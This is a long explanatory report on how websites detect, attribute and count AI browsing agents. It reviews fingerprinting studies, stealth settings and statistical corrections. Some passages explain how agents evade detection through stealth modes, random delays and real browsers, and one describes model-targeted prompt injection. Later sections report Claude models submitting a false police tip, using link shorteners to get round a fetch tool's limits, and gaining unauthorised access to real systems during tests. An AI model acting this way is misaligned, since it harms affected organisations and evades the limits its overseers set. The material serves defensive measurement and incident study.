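| Browser Use cloud, default | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed with one of two models |
| Browser Use cloud, "stealth" | Blocked | Passed | Blocked | Blocked |

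Against the three defences individually, stealth settings did worse than the default in five of nine comparisons, better in two and the same in two. Crawl4AI's "undetected" setting got through the combined defences that had stopped its default version.

The two products failed for different reasons. Crawl4AI's stealth setting changed the browser's properties and request headers in ways that created unusual combinations. For instance, it reported a notification permission that isn't one of the standard values, and it gave false referrers naming other websites. If such a visit reached the boot shop's reports, the shop might credit a hiking blog with a visitor the blog never sent.

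Browser Use's IP addresses could reveal it as automated. With the stealth setting on, 98% of them belonged to hosting companies, compared with 2% in the ordinary cloud version, and Cloudflare and Google had already blacklisted some of them. Fayolle and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was deliberate or a mistake in the setup.

None of the stealth settings changed the TLS handshake much. The researchers also prompted agents to change their approach if a site blocked them, but this did not raise the overall success rate.

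Claude for Chrome has no advertised stealth setting, but it passed every defence when it ran on Sonnet 4.5. With Opus 4.5, it found the right place to click in one CAPTCHA but failed to click it. In this experiment, using a real browser on a laptop worked better than most attempts to imitate one.

The researchers could still identify Claude for Chrome from its browser details on their test machines. A site that judged its filters only by what they blocked would underestimate how much of this traffic it could recognise.

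### Why the traces may disappear

Most of the traces that exposed these stealth settings were software faults that developers can correct. Browser Use could stop sending stealth visits through data centres without changing its browser. Crawl4AI could stop reporting a permission value that real browsers don't use. Each correction would remove a signal that worked in February 2026, and a filter that depended on that signal would report fewer agents even if their number had grown.

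Such changes can come quickly. Fayolle and colleagues saw several tools change over four months of observation, and Amazon alleges that Perplexity got Comet past its barrier in less than a day. When Cloudflare published its account of Perplexity's undeclared requests, it predicted that the behaviour would almost certainly change in response. Publishing a trace helps other sites look for it, but also shows the developer what to fix. Behavioural traces can change too, for example when a developer adds random delays to an agent's actions.

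Making every detail of a disguise consistent is still difficult, and running a full browser and an advanced model for every visit costs much more than running a simple scraper. For now, that cost limits large-scale use to organisations with plenty of money. Fayolle and colleagues expect agents to become cheaper and more capable.

Better checks for contradictions won't catch an agent that uses an unmodified browser, because the browser gives no false details. Developers who want to avoid detection may therefore find it easier to use real browsers than to improve their imitations. Fayolle and colleagues suggest that websites may rely more on cryptographic proof of identity, such as Web Bot Auth, at least for agents whose makers agree to sign their requests.

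### Disguises that nobody has found

Researchers who start or buy visits themselves know the source of each one, so they can measure how often a filter misses a tool. They can't tell from this how many visits to other websites come from disguised tools, including tools that nobody has studied.

The choice of tools adds a bias. Fayolle and colleagues picked popular agents, and Venugopalan and colleagues bought from sellers who advertised openly. Someone who builds an effective disguise for private use has no reason to advertise it, so the tools in these studies may be easier to detect than those not included.

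Recording ordinary traffic doesn't solve the problem if a bot detector labels it. Venugopalan and colleagues criticize an earlier study of 36 billion requests to 14 commercial websites for relying on F5's commercial detector to decide which requests came from bots. Any bot the detector missed was counted as human, and its fingerprint became part of the study's description of human visitors. Collecting more requests would have added more of these errors and would not have helped identify them.

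Suppose the boot shop's filter examines October's 9,925 unsigned sessions and flags 200, all correctly. Its sensitivity was 80% if it missed 50 disguised agents, but only about 9% if it missed 2,000. Either way, the shop's report would show 200 agents and 9,725 apparent people.

Cloudflare's test of Perplexity got around this difficulty by planting information on sites that nobody else knew about and then looking for it in Perplexity's answers. This method can reveal a visit even if every request looks human. It works only for services that repeat what they have read to anyone who asks, and it can't show how many other visits took place. An agent that buys boots reports back to its own customer, so the shop never sees an answer it could check.

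## Attributing a visit to a product, a model or an operator

To find out whose agent visited its site, the boot shop needs either evidence from the visit itself or somebody else's records.

### Levels of attribution

| Level | Example | Evidence that can support it | Common obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of visitor | Browsing agent | Scripts run, pages opened, typing and mouse events | A good disguise |
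| Product | Claude for Chrome | A signature or declared name, or a match with recorded sessions of the same product | Updates and new products |
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Timing and choice of actions, compared with recorded sessions of the same model | The same model behaves differently in another product |
| Organisation running the agent | Anthropic, or a firm using its model | A signature, published addresses or the organisation's own records | Rented browsers and shared keys |
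| Person who set the task | The customer who wants boots | A shop account, an order or the AI company's records | Visits without a login |

The visitor in the Tuesday session that ended at the payment step was probably a browsing agent if the pointer jumped straight to every button. The shop could name the product if the request carried a signature, or if the browser details matched a product the shop had tested. It could name the customer only if the agent had signed in to the customer's account.

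A site can correctly attribute a visit at one level, such as the product, without being able to attribute it at another, such as the model. Fayolle and colleagues ran Claude for Chrome on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, so a site that recognises the extension doesn't know which model is running. Developers can also run Claude Opus 4.6 inside Browser Use, so knowing the model doesn't identify the product.

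### Six agents on one test site

*Whose Agent Are You?* tests how well a website can identify the product behind a visit. Its system, MARK, records the timing of requests, the TLS handshake, the request headers and the visitor's actions on the page.

Three of the six agents tested (AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern) are open-source harnesses, meaning software that connects a language model to a browser and carries out the model's actions. All three ran on GPT-5.4-mini. The Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents each ran on their own company's model.

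Each agent went through the same seven pages 30 times. Two pages had identical forms, but only one form worked. On another page, a button appeared only when the pointer passed over a panel. The last page waited 1.5 to 3 seconds before responding to a click. Thirty people also went through the pages, and three ordinary crawlers visited the site 30 times each.

The researchers trained a classifier on 29 runs of each kind of visitor and tested it on the remaining run, then repeated this until they had tested every run. The table gives F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and combine how often the classifier's labels were right with how many of the real cases it found. The averages cover the six agents and the people.

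| Evidence | Average | Claude | Gemini | ChatGPT | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request timing | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| TLS handshake | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Request headers | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| Actions in the page | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| All four | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The published averages for the first three rows are higher, at 0.85, 0.74 and 0.79, because they include crawlers, which were easy to identify from timing, handshakes or headers alone. Crawlers ran no JavaScript, so the last two rows exclude them.

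The classifier made no mistakes in 210 visits when it used actions in the page, so adding the other evidence could not improve the result. This is strong evidence that these six agents behaved differently on these seven pages, but weaker evidence about other websites, partly because the pages helped to separate the agents.

Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern skipped the page with the delayed response in all 30 runs. The researchers think these agents list the pages before starting and tend to drop the last one. MARK's behavioural features include which pages a visitor opened, so the classifier could use the missing page to tell these four from AutoGen and Browser Use. The boot shop doesn't give visitors a fixed list of pages, so it would not have this clue.

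Only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked the button that appeared under the pointer, so a click on it was another clue of this kind. Both read a structured version of the page, either alongside a screenshot or instead of one, and may have found the button there.

The test included only 30 people, so the real false-positive rate could be nearly 10%. The researchers also didn't test the classifier on later versions of the agents, and they expect its performance to decline as agents change.

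### Identification after three requests

MARK can also classify a visit before it ends. After three requests, the combined classifier's average F1 score was just above 0.6. A visitor can make three requests while the first page is still loading its images and scripts.

After the first few requests, attribution relied mostly on headers and handshakes, because few visitors had clicked or typed anything. Timing was much less useful, scoring only about 0.3, because a handful of intervals gives a poor estimate of an agent's usual pace.

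The researchers suggest that a site could first show a page with nothing sensitive on it, identify the visitor there and then decide what to show next. At a score of 0.6, the site would often show the wrong content.

### Why three agents looked alike on the network

The Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents had almost the same handshakes and headers. All three identified themselves as a headless version of Chrome and sent no preferred language. Gemini's score of 0 means the classifier correctly identified none of its 30 runs from either the handshake or the headers.

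Claude worked quickly and Gemini slowly, both at a regular pace. ChatGPT acted in bursts separated by long pauses, and seven of its runs took about 700 seconds. The three agents also differed slightly but consistently in their mouse movements and in how many keys they pressed.

*Whose Agent Are You?* suggests that the three agents may share infrastructure. A simpler explanation is that the researchers ran all three in similar browsers. The paper labels Claude's software `computer-use-2025-11-24`, which is a tool for developers, who normally supply the browser. Claude for Chrome works in the customer's browser, so it would not report a headless browser.

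The ChatGPT agent in this study also differs from the OpenAI cloud agent recorded in earlier tests, which had an unusual handshake and an ordinary Chrome user-agent string. In MARK's records, about 98% of the ChatGPT agent's connections used the common Chrome handshake, and its headers identified it as headless Chrome. A classifier that the boot shop trained on one of these versions might not recognise the other, even though both are "ChatGPT".

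Some of the network differences between the agents came from the computers they ran on. Chrome prefers one encryption method if the processor has special circuits for it and another if it doesn't. This split the six agents into two groups, with Browser Use and Skyvern in one and the other four in the second. Moving Browser Use to a different server could change which group it falls in.

The researchers checked for this by removing features that might identify the machine, network or browser. The average TLS score, including crawlers, fell only from 0.74 to 0.71, but the score for people fell from 0.97 to 0.84. All 30 participants had used the research team's laptop to keep their own addresses private, so the original classifier had probably learned to recognise that laptop.

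### Conflicting results on mouse movement

MARK recorded mouse movement from the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents. This is compatible with the jumps that FP-Agent found, because MARK's figure is only the total distance between recorded pointer positions.

Suppose an agent clicks in a text box and then on a button 160 pixels below it. If the pointer jumps, the page records two positions 160 pixels apart. A person might take half a second to make the same movement. MARK records at most one position every 16 milliseconds, so the person would leave about 30 positions along a path slightly longer than 160 pixels. The path lengths are nearly the same, so only the number of positions distinguishes the jump from the person's movement.

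The two studies also tested different software. FP-Agent used the Claude for Chrome extension, which usually filled text fields directly. MARK's Claude agent pressed between 40 and 70 keys in a session, so it was evidently using other software to carry out its actions. A developer's tool could also move the pointer differently.

The apparent conflict over Skyvern comes from inconsistent reporting. A caption in *Whose Agent Are You?* describes Skyvern's behaviour as human-like, but the text reports that Skyvern had the shortest mouse path of the six agents and pressed almost no keys. The text agrees better with FP-Agent, which found that Skyvern filled in most of a long entry without typing it.

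### Recognising the model

Agents with the same harness can behave differently if they run on different models. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tested whether a website could identify the model from an agent's actions alone.

Fourteen models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ran in the same harness, Midscene.js. It sends the model a screenshot and turns the model's output into clicks, scrolls and key presses. Each model attempted 600 questions on Wikipedia and 450 shopping tasks on Amazon, once each, in the same browser with the same window size.

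A script in each page recorded the events, and the researchers reduced each session to 41 features. These included the average time between clicks, how far down the page the agent scrolled, and where on the screen it clicked. The classifier received no headers, addresses or browser details.

Its average F1 score across the 14 models was between 0.73 and 0.79, depending on the set of tasks. Random guessing would score about 0.07. The paper's headline figure of 96% is the score for one model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of Wikipedia questions. The score for Claude Opus 4.6 was between 0.66 and 0.75, and the lowest score for any model was 0.45.

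Across all 14 models, accuracy and identifiability had no significant correlation, so the classifier was not simply recognising how capable each model was. On one set of questions, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88% correctly, and the classifier identified it with an F1 score of 0.69. UI-TARS, a small model specialised in operating screens, answered 3% correctly but was easier to identify, with a score of 0.90.

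Identifying the model was harder when there were more candidates. On one set of Wikipedia questions, the average score was 0.97 with two models to choose from and 0.78 with 14. A public website could receive visits from many more than 14 models.

Short visits were also hard to attribute. The average score was 0.27 after ten events, 0.41 after 30 and 0.72 after 100. Every key press counts as an event, so an agent that types a full delivery address might produce 100 events. An agent that opens seven of the boot shop's pages and clicks a few buttons might produce about 30, and the shop would often name the wrong model.

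The shop would probably need to collect its own training data. A classifier trained on Wikipedia scored 0.30 on Amazon, and one trained on Amazon scored 0.26 on Wikipedia. Even when a classifier was trained on one set of Wikipedia questions and tested on another, it scored only 0.41 to 0.50. Training on both sets of tasks from a site brought the score on that site back up to between 0.71 and 0.81.

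### Changing the harness

Lugoloobi and colleagues repeated the experiment in Browser Use with six of the models. Browser Use gives the model the page's text as well as a screenshot. The table shows average F1 scores on one set of Wikipedia questions and one set of shopping tasks. Random guessing among six models would score about 0.17.

| Harness in the training data | Tested on Midscene.js | Tested on Browser Use |
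|---|---|---|
| Midscene.js | 0.81–0.83 | 0.10–0.16 |
| Browser Use | 0.10–0.21 | 0.80–0.81 |
| Both | 0.75–0.81 | 0.74–0.78 |

The classifier identified models well in a harness it was trained on but did no better than guessing in a new one, because the behavior it had learned for each model was mostly specific to that harness. Training on both harnesses restored most of the accuracy, but only in those two.

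The three open-source agents in MARK all used GPT-5.4-mini, so the differences in their behaviour must have come mainly from their harnesses. The seven products in FP-Agent differ in their harnesses and often in their models too, so its results can't show whether its classifier recognised the harness or the model.

The boot shop would need recordings of each combination of model and harness to name the model behind every agent. Fourteen models in ten harnesses make 140 combinations, and a new version of either could require new recordings. Training takes about three seconds for 14 models, but collecting the sessions took Lugoloobi and colleagues about three days and $2,890 in fees for the commercial models. About a third of the sessions would have been nearly as good for training.

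### Closed and open sets

Most of these scores come from closed-set identification, in which every visitor belongs to a group the classifier was trained on. If the boot shop trains a classifier on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, it will label every session as one of those three, so it will mislabel any session run by a fourth model.

This can distort a count even if the classifier makes no other mistakes. Suppose 200 agent sessions reach the shop in a month, 150 from the three known models and 50 from a new one. The closed-set classifier attributes all 200 to the known models and overstates their combined total by a third. It would also attribute to a known model any customer session that an earlier filter had mistaken for an agent's. Lugoloobi and colleagues assume that the site has already separated agents from people, and their data include no human sessions.

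In open-set identification, the classifier can label a session "unknown". To test this, the researchers removed each model in turn from the training data and checked whether the classifier could tell that model's sessions from those of the other 13.

The measure was AUROC, which here is the probability that the classifier rates a random session from the missing model as less familiar than a random session from a known model. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect classifier 1.

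Most models scored above 0.6, which is better than chance but of little practical use. At 0.6, the classifier would put four in ten such pairs in the wrong order. The best result was 0.84, for GPT-5.4 on one set of Wikipedia questions.

Seed-2.0-Lite was one of the easiest models to name in the closed-set test, but when it was left out of training, it scored between 0.38 and 0.47 on three of the four sets of tasks. The classifier tended to match it to a known model with more confidence than it showed for the models it had trained on. This can happen because a classifier learns the boundaries between known models, and a new model with extreme behaviour may fall far to one side of a boundary, where the classifier assigns a known name with the most confidence.

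Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that a site could use the "unknown" label to decide when to collect data on a new model. This is sensible if the site treats the label as a reason to investigate, but the number of "unknown" sessions would be a poor estimate of how many came from new models.

### Random delays and standard instructions

The classifier relied heavily on timing, such as how long an agent waited before its first action and how much its pauses varied. An agent's developer can easily change these timings by adding random delays. When Lugoloobi and colleagues added such delays, the original classifier's scores fell sharply, and they fell further as the delays grew.

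Retraining the classifier on sessions with delays recovered most of the lost performance. The retrained classifier relied more on the agent's actions, such as where it clicked and how often it pressed keys like Enter and Tab. Delays therefore hide the model only from sites that have not retrained their classifiers in this way.

Giving the models the same instructions had a similar effect. The researchers told four models in Browser Use to follow a fixed shopping procedure, beginning with one short search and then inspecting the results in order. The original classifier's score fell from 0.92 to 0.44, but a classifier trained on sessions with the new instructions scored 0.96.

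To retrain its classifier, a site needs sessions whose model it already knows. The boot shop could collect these for a public product by running the product itself and recording the sessions. It could not do this for a company's private agent, which has its own delays and instructions, and it might not notice that its old classifier had stopped working.

Timing can also change even when an agent isn't trying to hide, because a model's speed depends partly on the computers that run it. The researchers tested three models on two different serving programs. Classifiers trained on one program still scored 0.83 to 0.84 on the other, compared with 0.94 to 0.97 after training on both. They did not vary the processors or the distance to the servers, and heavy demand on an AI company's servers might also affect the results in ways they did not test.

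AI companies have a security reason to hide which model an agent runs. A hostile website that recognised the model could choose a prompt injection (a hidden instruction meant to take control of an agent) known to work on it. The site could then show the injection only to agents running that model, so a security check using another model would find nothing wrong.

### Who traced Claude's false police tip

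Identifying the organisation behind an agent often depends on records the website doesn't have. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect tips, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages.

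The police did not trace the tip. They said they knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* dates that notice to 7 October, 81 days after the tip was submitted. The police then found the tip in the website's records, labelled as spam. Fortune reports that the website had never forwarded it to them.

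The website had labeled a false tip as spam and kept it from investigators without identifying the sender. The label doesn't show that the site had detected an AI agent, because people and simple scripts send spam too. If the police had counted AI submissions before October, they would probably have missed this one.

Anthropic, which had developed and run the model, made the attribution. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that the company observed this kind of behaviour in its own testing and use. Anthropic most likely found the tip in a transcript, a record of a model's instructions and actions. The police records then confirmed that the form had arrived. A website that deleted its records after 60 days would have had nothing to compare with Anthropic's account.

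If the request had been signed, the police could have traced it to Anthropic in July, but the signature would not have shown that the visit was part of a test, or whether anybody had intended the model to send a tip.

Some other actions that Anthropic reported would have been even harder for a website to recognise. In one group of cases, Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its page-fetching tool. The destination website would have received what looked like a normal request, and only somebody who knew the tool's limits could tell that Claude had got around them.

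### Searching a developer's records

A developer can search its transcripts, as Anthropic did in an earlier investigation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access.

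That search missed some transcripts. Anthropic came across them in August while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident among them, from January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage picked out 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses. Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

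No website could run such a search, because each has records only of its own visitors. But a developer's search can still miss cases, as the first one did, and its results depend on what the developer looks for. Anthropic's October report covers the company's own evaluations and internal use, so it can't show how often customers' agents took similar actions.

### When the developer does not run the agent

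The developer, the operator and the organisation that designed the task can all be different. In the four security incidents, Anthropic developed the models, but an outside partner built the tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

In another case, the operator was the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. It gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately allowed internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

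AISI reported those actions on 4 August, and Anthropic published its assessment on 23 October. If an affected organisation had correctly identified the model as Claude, it might have blamed the actions on a test by Anthropic, although AISI had chosen the exercise and the internet settings.

A developer may have no record if other people run its model on their own computers. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran nine of their 14 models this way, including models from Google and Alibaba. If one of those agents had sent a false tip to the police, its developer would have had no transcript to search, so the police would have had to find the person or organisation running it.

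## Estimating the share of agents from imperfect filters

Counting the visits a filter flags gives an unreliable estimate of the share that come from agents, because the filter misses some agent visits and flags some non-agent visits. When agents are rare, the false flags usually distort the estimate more than the misses do, because there are many more non-agent visits to flag by mistake.

### From the flagged share to the true share

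Let p be the true share of visits made by agents, and q the share the filter flags. The filter's sensitivity, s, is the share of agent visits it flags, and its false-positive rate, f, is the share of all other visits it flags. Correct flags then make up s × p of all visits and false flags make up f × (1 − p), so:

q = s p + f (1 − p)

This is the same as q = f + p (s − f). Subtracting f and dividing by s − f gives the true share:

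p = (q − f) / (s − f)

The correction comes from medicine, where a test for a disease also misses some cases and flags some healthy people. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of positive results is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave a formula to adjust it. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that the formula fails if s equals f, because a filter that flags agents and everyone else at the same rate will flag the same share of visits however many agents there are.

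### A million visits

Suppose a shop receives 1,000,000 visits, and agents make 2,000 of them (0.2%). Its filter has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.01.

| Visitor | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Everyone else | 9,980 | 988,020 | 998,000 |
| All visits | 11,780 | 988,220 | 1,000,000 |

The filter flags almost six times as many visits as agents made, and only about 15% of the flagged visits came from agents. *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020) gives a similar medical example. If 1% of people have a disease and a test is 95% accurate for both the sick and the healthy, only 16% of those who test positive have it.

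The correction gives (0.01178 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.002, the true share of 0.2%. The correction is exact here because the example supplies the exact error rates. A real shop would have only estimates of them, and the table shows how small errors in those estimates change the result.

| Assumed s | Assumed f | Estimated share | Estimated agent visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.20% | 2,000 |
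| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.42% | 4,238 |
| 0.9 | 0.012 | −0.02% | −248 |
| 0.8 | 0.010 | 0.23% | 2,253 |
| 1.0 | 0.010 | 0.18% | 1,798 |

An error of 0.2 percentage points in the false-positive rate f either doubles the estimate or makes it negative, while an error of ten points in the sensitivity s changes it by only about an eighth. This is because f applies to the 998,000 non-agent visits and s to only the 2,000 agent visits.

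A negative estimate of the agent share means the assumed false-positive rate is higher than the share of visits the filter flagged. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) reports that the correction often produces negative estimates. Rounding them up to zero would hide the possibility that the assumed rate is wrong for this traffic. Gelman and Carpenter instead use a Bayesian model, which keeps the estimated share between 0 and 1 and includes the uncertainty about both error rates in the result.

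Gelman and Carpenter applied the method to a disputed study of coronavirus antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, in April 2020. Of 3,330 residents tested, 50 (1.5%) were positive. After adjusting for the make-up of the sample, the study estimated that between 2.5% and 4.2% of residents had been infected. But the test had also given two false positives in 401 samples known to be negative, so its false-positive rate might have been high enough to explain nearly all of the 50. Gelman and Carpenter estimated that the infected share was between 0 and 1.8%.

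Growth in the agent share is easier to estimate than its level. If the number of agent visits in the example doubles to 4,000 and total visits stay the same, the filter flags 13,560 visits instead of 11,780. Dividing the increase in q by s − f gives a rise in the agent share of 0.2 percentage points, and the result is almost the same whether the shop assumes f is 0.008, 0.01 or 0.012. This works only if both error rates stay constant between the two months. If a browser update raised f by 0.2 points, q would increase by about as much as it did when agent visits doubled.

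### A perfect score on 109 human sessions

FP-Agent made no mistakes when it combined browser details with behaviour, but Wang and colleagues tested it on only about 109 human sessions. If the real false-positive rate were 2.7%, 109 independent sessions would still produce no false flags about 5% of the time, so the test can't rule out rates up to 2.7% by the usual 95% standard.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend that surgeons who have not had a particular complication in more than 30 cases estimate the upper limit of its rate as about 3 divided by the number of cases. For 109 sessions with no events, that gives 2.8%.

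If agents make 0.2% of visits, there are 499 other visits for each agent visit. A false-positive rate of 2.7% would produce more than 13 false flags per agent visit, and the filter would flag about 2.9% of all visits. The filter's actual false-positive rate may be far lower, but the experiment was too small to show it. To be confident that false flags did not outnumber agents, the researchers would have needed about 1,500 independent human sessions with no false flags.

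The 109 sessions were not independent either, because they came from at most 56 students. If each student behaved the same way in every session, the test contained at most 56 separate observations, and the upper limit would be at least 5.2%, or about 26 false flags per agent.

### Measuring sensitivity with seeded visits

A site can measure the filter's sensitivity by sending test agents to itself and checking what share of them the filter flags. The boot shop could give each test agent a web address containing a random code, hide the code from the filter, and use it afterwards to identify the test visits.

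This measures sensitivity to one product doing one task, but the correction needs the average over all visiting agents. Suppose the filter catches 98% of visits from a cloud agent and 60% of those from an extension in the customer's browser. Its overall sensitivity is 0.79 if the two are equally common, but 0.64 if the extension accounts for nine in ten agent visits. The shop doesn't know the mix, which is part of what it wants to find out. If it assumed 0.79 when the true value was 0.64, and f was 0.01, its estimate would be about 20% too low.

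That error is tolerable compared with the errors from f. A worse error is possible if many agents are privately built and disguised, because the shop can't send itself copies of software it has never seen.

### Measuring false positives with panels

To measure the false-positive rate, a site can recruit people, confirm that they are not using agents, and record their visits. Edwards and colleagues give Rogan and Gladen's formula for the uncertainty in the corrected estimate. With this formula, in the million-visit example, a panel of 10,000 human visits would leave a margin of about ±0.22 percentage points from uncertainty in the false-positive rate alone, which is more than the 0.2% share the shop is trying to measure. Reducing the margin to ±0.04 points would take about 310,000 human visits.

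Edwards and colleagues show how a small panel can make a corrected estimate imprecise. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. Other researchers had checked the same rapid test on only 32 uninfected people, with one false positive. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points.

The panel must also resemble the site's ordinary visitors, including those who use phones, screen readers or password managers. Edwards and colleagues think the lack of suitable information about error rates may be the largest barrier to using the correction.

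Even a perfect human panel would miss the older bots, whose visits count towards f because it covers all visits not made by agents. Suppose these bots make 5% of such visits, and the filter flags 20% of the bot visits and 0.2% of the human visits. The panel would give a false-positive rate of 0.2%, but the true rate would be about 1.2%. The shop could reduce this error by removing declared bots first and running its own checkout-testing scripts through the filter.

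An easier method is to run the filter on recordings from before browsing agents came into use, when nearly every visit it flags must be a false positive. Browsers and customers' habits have changed since then, so the resulting false-positive rate would be only a rough guide, and few sites will have kept detailed enough recordings.

### Checking a sample by hand

Staff can also check a random sample of flagged visits and decide which came from agents. This estimates the number of correct flags without requiring a value for f. If the large shop checked 500 of its 11,780 flagged visits and found that 76 came from agents, it could estimate that about 1,400 to 2,200 of all its flagged visits did.

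Finding the agents the filter missed is much harder. Only 200 of the 988,220 unflagged visits came from agents, or about one in 5,000. A sample of 1,000 unflagged visits would probably contain none, and finding none would still be consistent with nearly 3,000 missed agent visits.

Human reviewers make mistakes too. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, a study of fault detection in industrial machines, used the Rogan–Gladen correction to account for its reviewers' errors. Their false-positive rate was 57.9% in a blind test of hard cases. For everyday use, the study assumed rates of 5–10% for easy groups of recordings and 15–30% for a group with many hard ones.

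Flagged visits are likely to be hard to label, because the filter has selected the people who look most like agents. If reviewers at the large shop recognised every agent but mistook 10% of the wrongly flagged visits for agent visits, they would conclude that 24% of flagged visits came from agents, when the true figure is 15%. Reviewers who look at the same clicks and key presses as the filter may also repeat its errors. Emailing customers to ask whether they used an agent for an order would provide separate evidence, but only about visits that ended in an order. Asking on the page would be less reliable, because the agent might answer.

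### Capture-recapture with two detectors

Capture-recapture estimates how many agents two detectors have both missed. Ecologists developed it to count wild animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and later see how many of a second catch carry the mark. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* gives the formula for two lists:

N = N_A × N_B / N_AB

Suppose detector A uses browser details and finds 1,000 agent visits, detector B uses typing and mouse movement and finds 800, and both detectors find 400 of the same visits. Detector A found half of the visits that B found, so it presumably finds half of all agent visits. Since it found 1,000, the estimated total is 2,000.

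That reasoning requires the two detectors to be independent, meaning that an agent's chance of being on one list doesn't depend on whether it is on the other. But agents that evade one detector will often evade the other. In the next example, half of the 2,000 agent visits come from disguised agents that both detectors usually miss.

| Agents | Visits | A finds | B finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
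| Easy to recognise | 1,000 | 900 | 700 | 630 |
| Disguised | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| All | 2,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 640 |

The formula gives an estimate of 1,000 × 800 / 640 = 1,250 agents, which leaves out more than a third of the true total. The lists overlap heavily because both contain mostly agents that are easy to detect, and this overlap makes the detectors look more thorough than they are. If the disguise had worked perfectly against both detectors, the estimate would have been 1,000.

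*Generating contingency tables with fixed marginal probabilities and dependence structures* (2023) points out that data from two lists can't show whether the lists are independent. It suggests dividing the population into groups and estimating each separately. Here the formula would give the correct 1,000 for each row of the table, but the shop would need to know which agents were disguised. It could more easily separate phones from computers, or data-centre connections from home ones, which might remove some of the bias. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources, because a third can be used to assess how far the first two depend on each other. A third detector won't help with agents that evade all three.

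False flags cause a much larger error in the opposite direction. *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, which used the method on hospital records, lists the condition that every case must be real. Suppose the detectors in the first example each also flag 1% of the 998,000 non-agent visits, independently of each other. The lists grow to 10,980 and 10,780 visits, but the overlap grows only to about 500. The formula then gives about 237,000 agent visits instead of 2,000. A site would have to remove the false flags before using capture-recapture.

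### A random sample in place of the second detector

The lists are independent by design if one of them is a random sample of all visits, however unrepresentative the other is. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, call this sample an anchor stream. They estimated how many breast cancer patients in Atlanta had suffered a recurrence by combining hospitals' reports with a staff review of medical records for a random sample of 200 patients.

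The large shop could check all 11,780 flagged visits, confirm 1,800 agents, and then check a random 1% of all its visits. Among those 10,000 visits it might find 20 agents, 18 that the filter had flagged and two that it had missed. Each missed agent in the 1% sample represents 100 in the full traffic, so the estimated total is 1,800 + 2 × 100 = 2,000. The standard error is about 140 visits, compared with about 440 for an estimate from the random sample alone.

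Doerfler and colleagues assume that reviewers classify every case correctly. Their reviewers had medical records, but a web session often leaves no comparable evidence. Mislabelling one person as an agent among the sample's 9,980 other visitors would add 100 agents to the estimate.

### Estimating automation without labelling visits

In August 2026, Herley, in *Estimating the Amount of Script-generated Traffic in a Mixture* (2026), proposed a method that needs neither error rates nor verdicts on individual visits. It requires two features that are unrelated in human traffic, such as place and time. Suppose people's visits to the boot shop always divide between Britain and other countries in the same proportion, and the shop records these sessions:

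| Week | From Britain | From abroad |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Second | 8,000 | 3,000 |

The largest human audience that fits both weeks is 8,000 sessions from Britain and 2,000 from abroad each week, so at least 1,000 of the 21,000 sessions must be automated. Herley's method searches for the largest such audience across many places and times and adds a confidence interval to allow for chance.

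Herley tested it on the followers of Twitter accounts. The estimated share of bots was over 90% for accounts with large followings that were for sale, and below 20% for the accounts of several academic conferences and well-known researchers.

The method suits click fraud, whose operators choose where and when their bots appear. It is less promising for agents that work for customers, because these agents may visit from the same places and at the same hours as the customers. If the places and hours matched exactly, the method would detect no automation. In the boot shop's case, the extra foreign sessions might also be people responding to a review in a foreign magazine.

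### When a count is a lower bound

A count of declared agents is a lower bound on agent visits if signatures or published addresses confirm every visit counted. A count based on unverified names is usually a lower bound only on all automated visits. The count must use the same unit as the total it bounds, and a lower bound on browsing agents must exclude visits by crawlers and fetchers.

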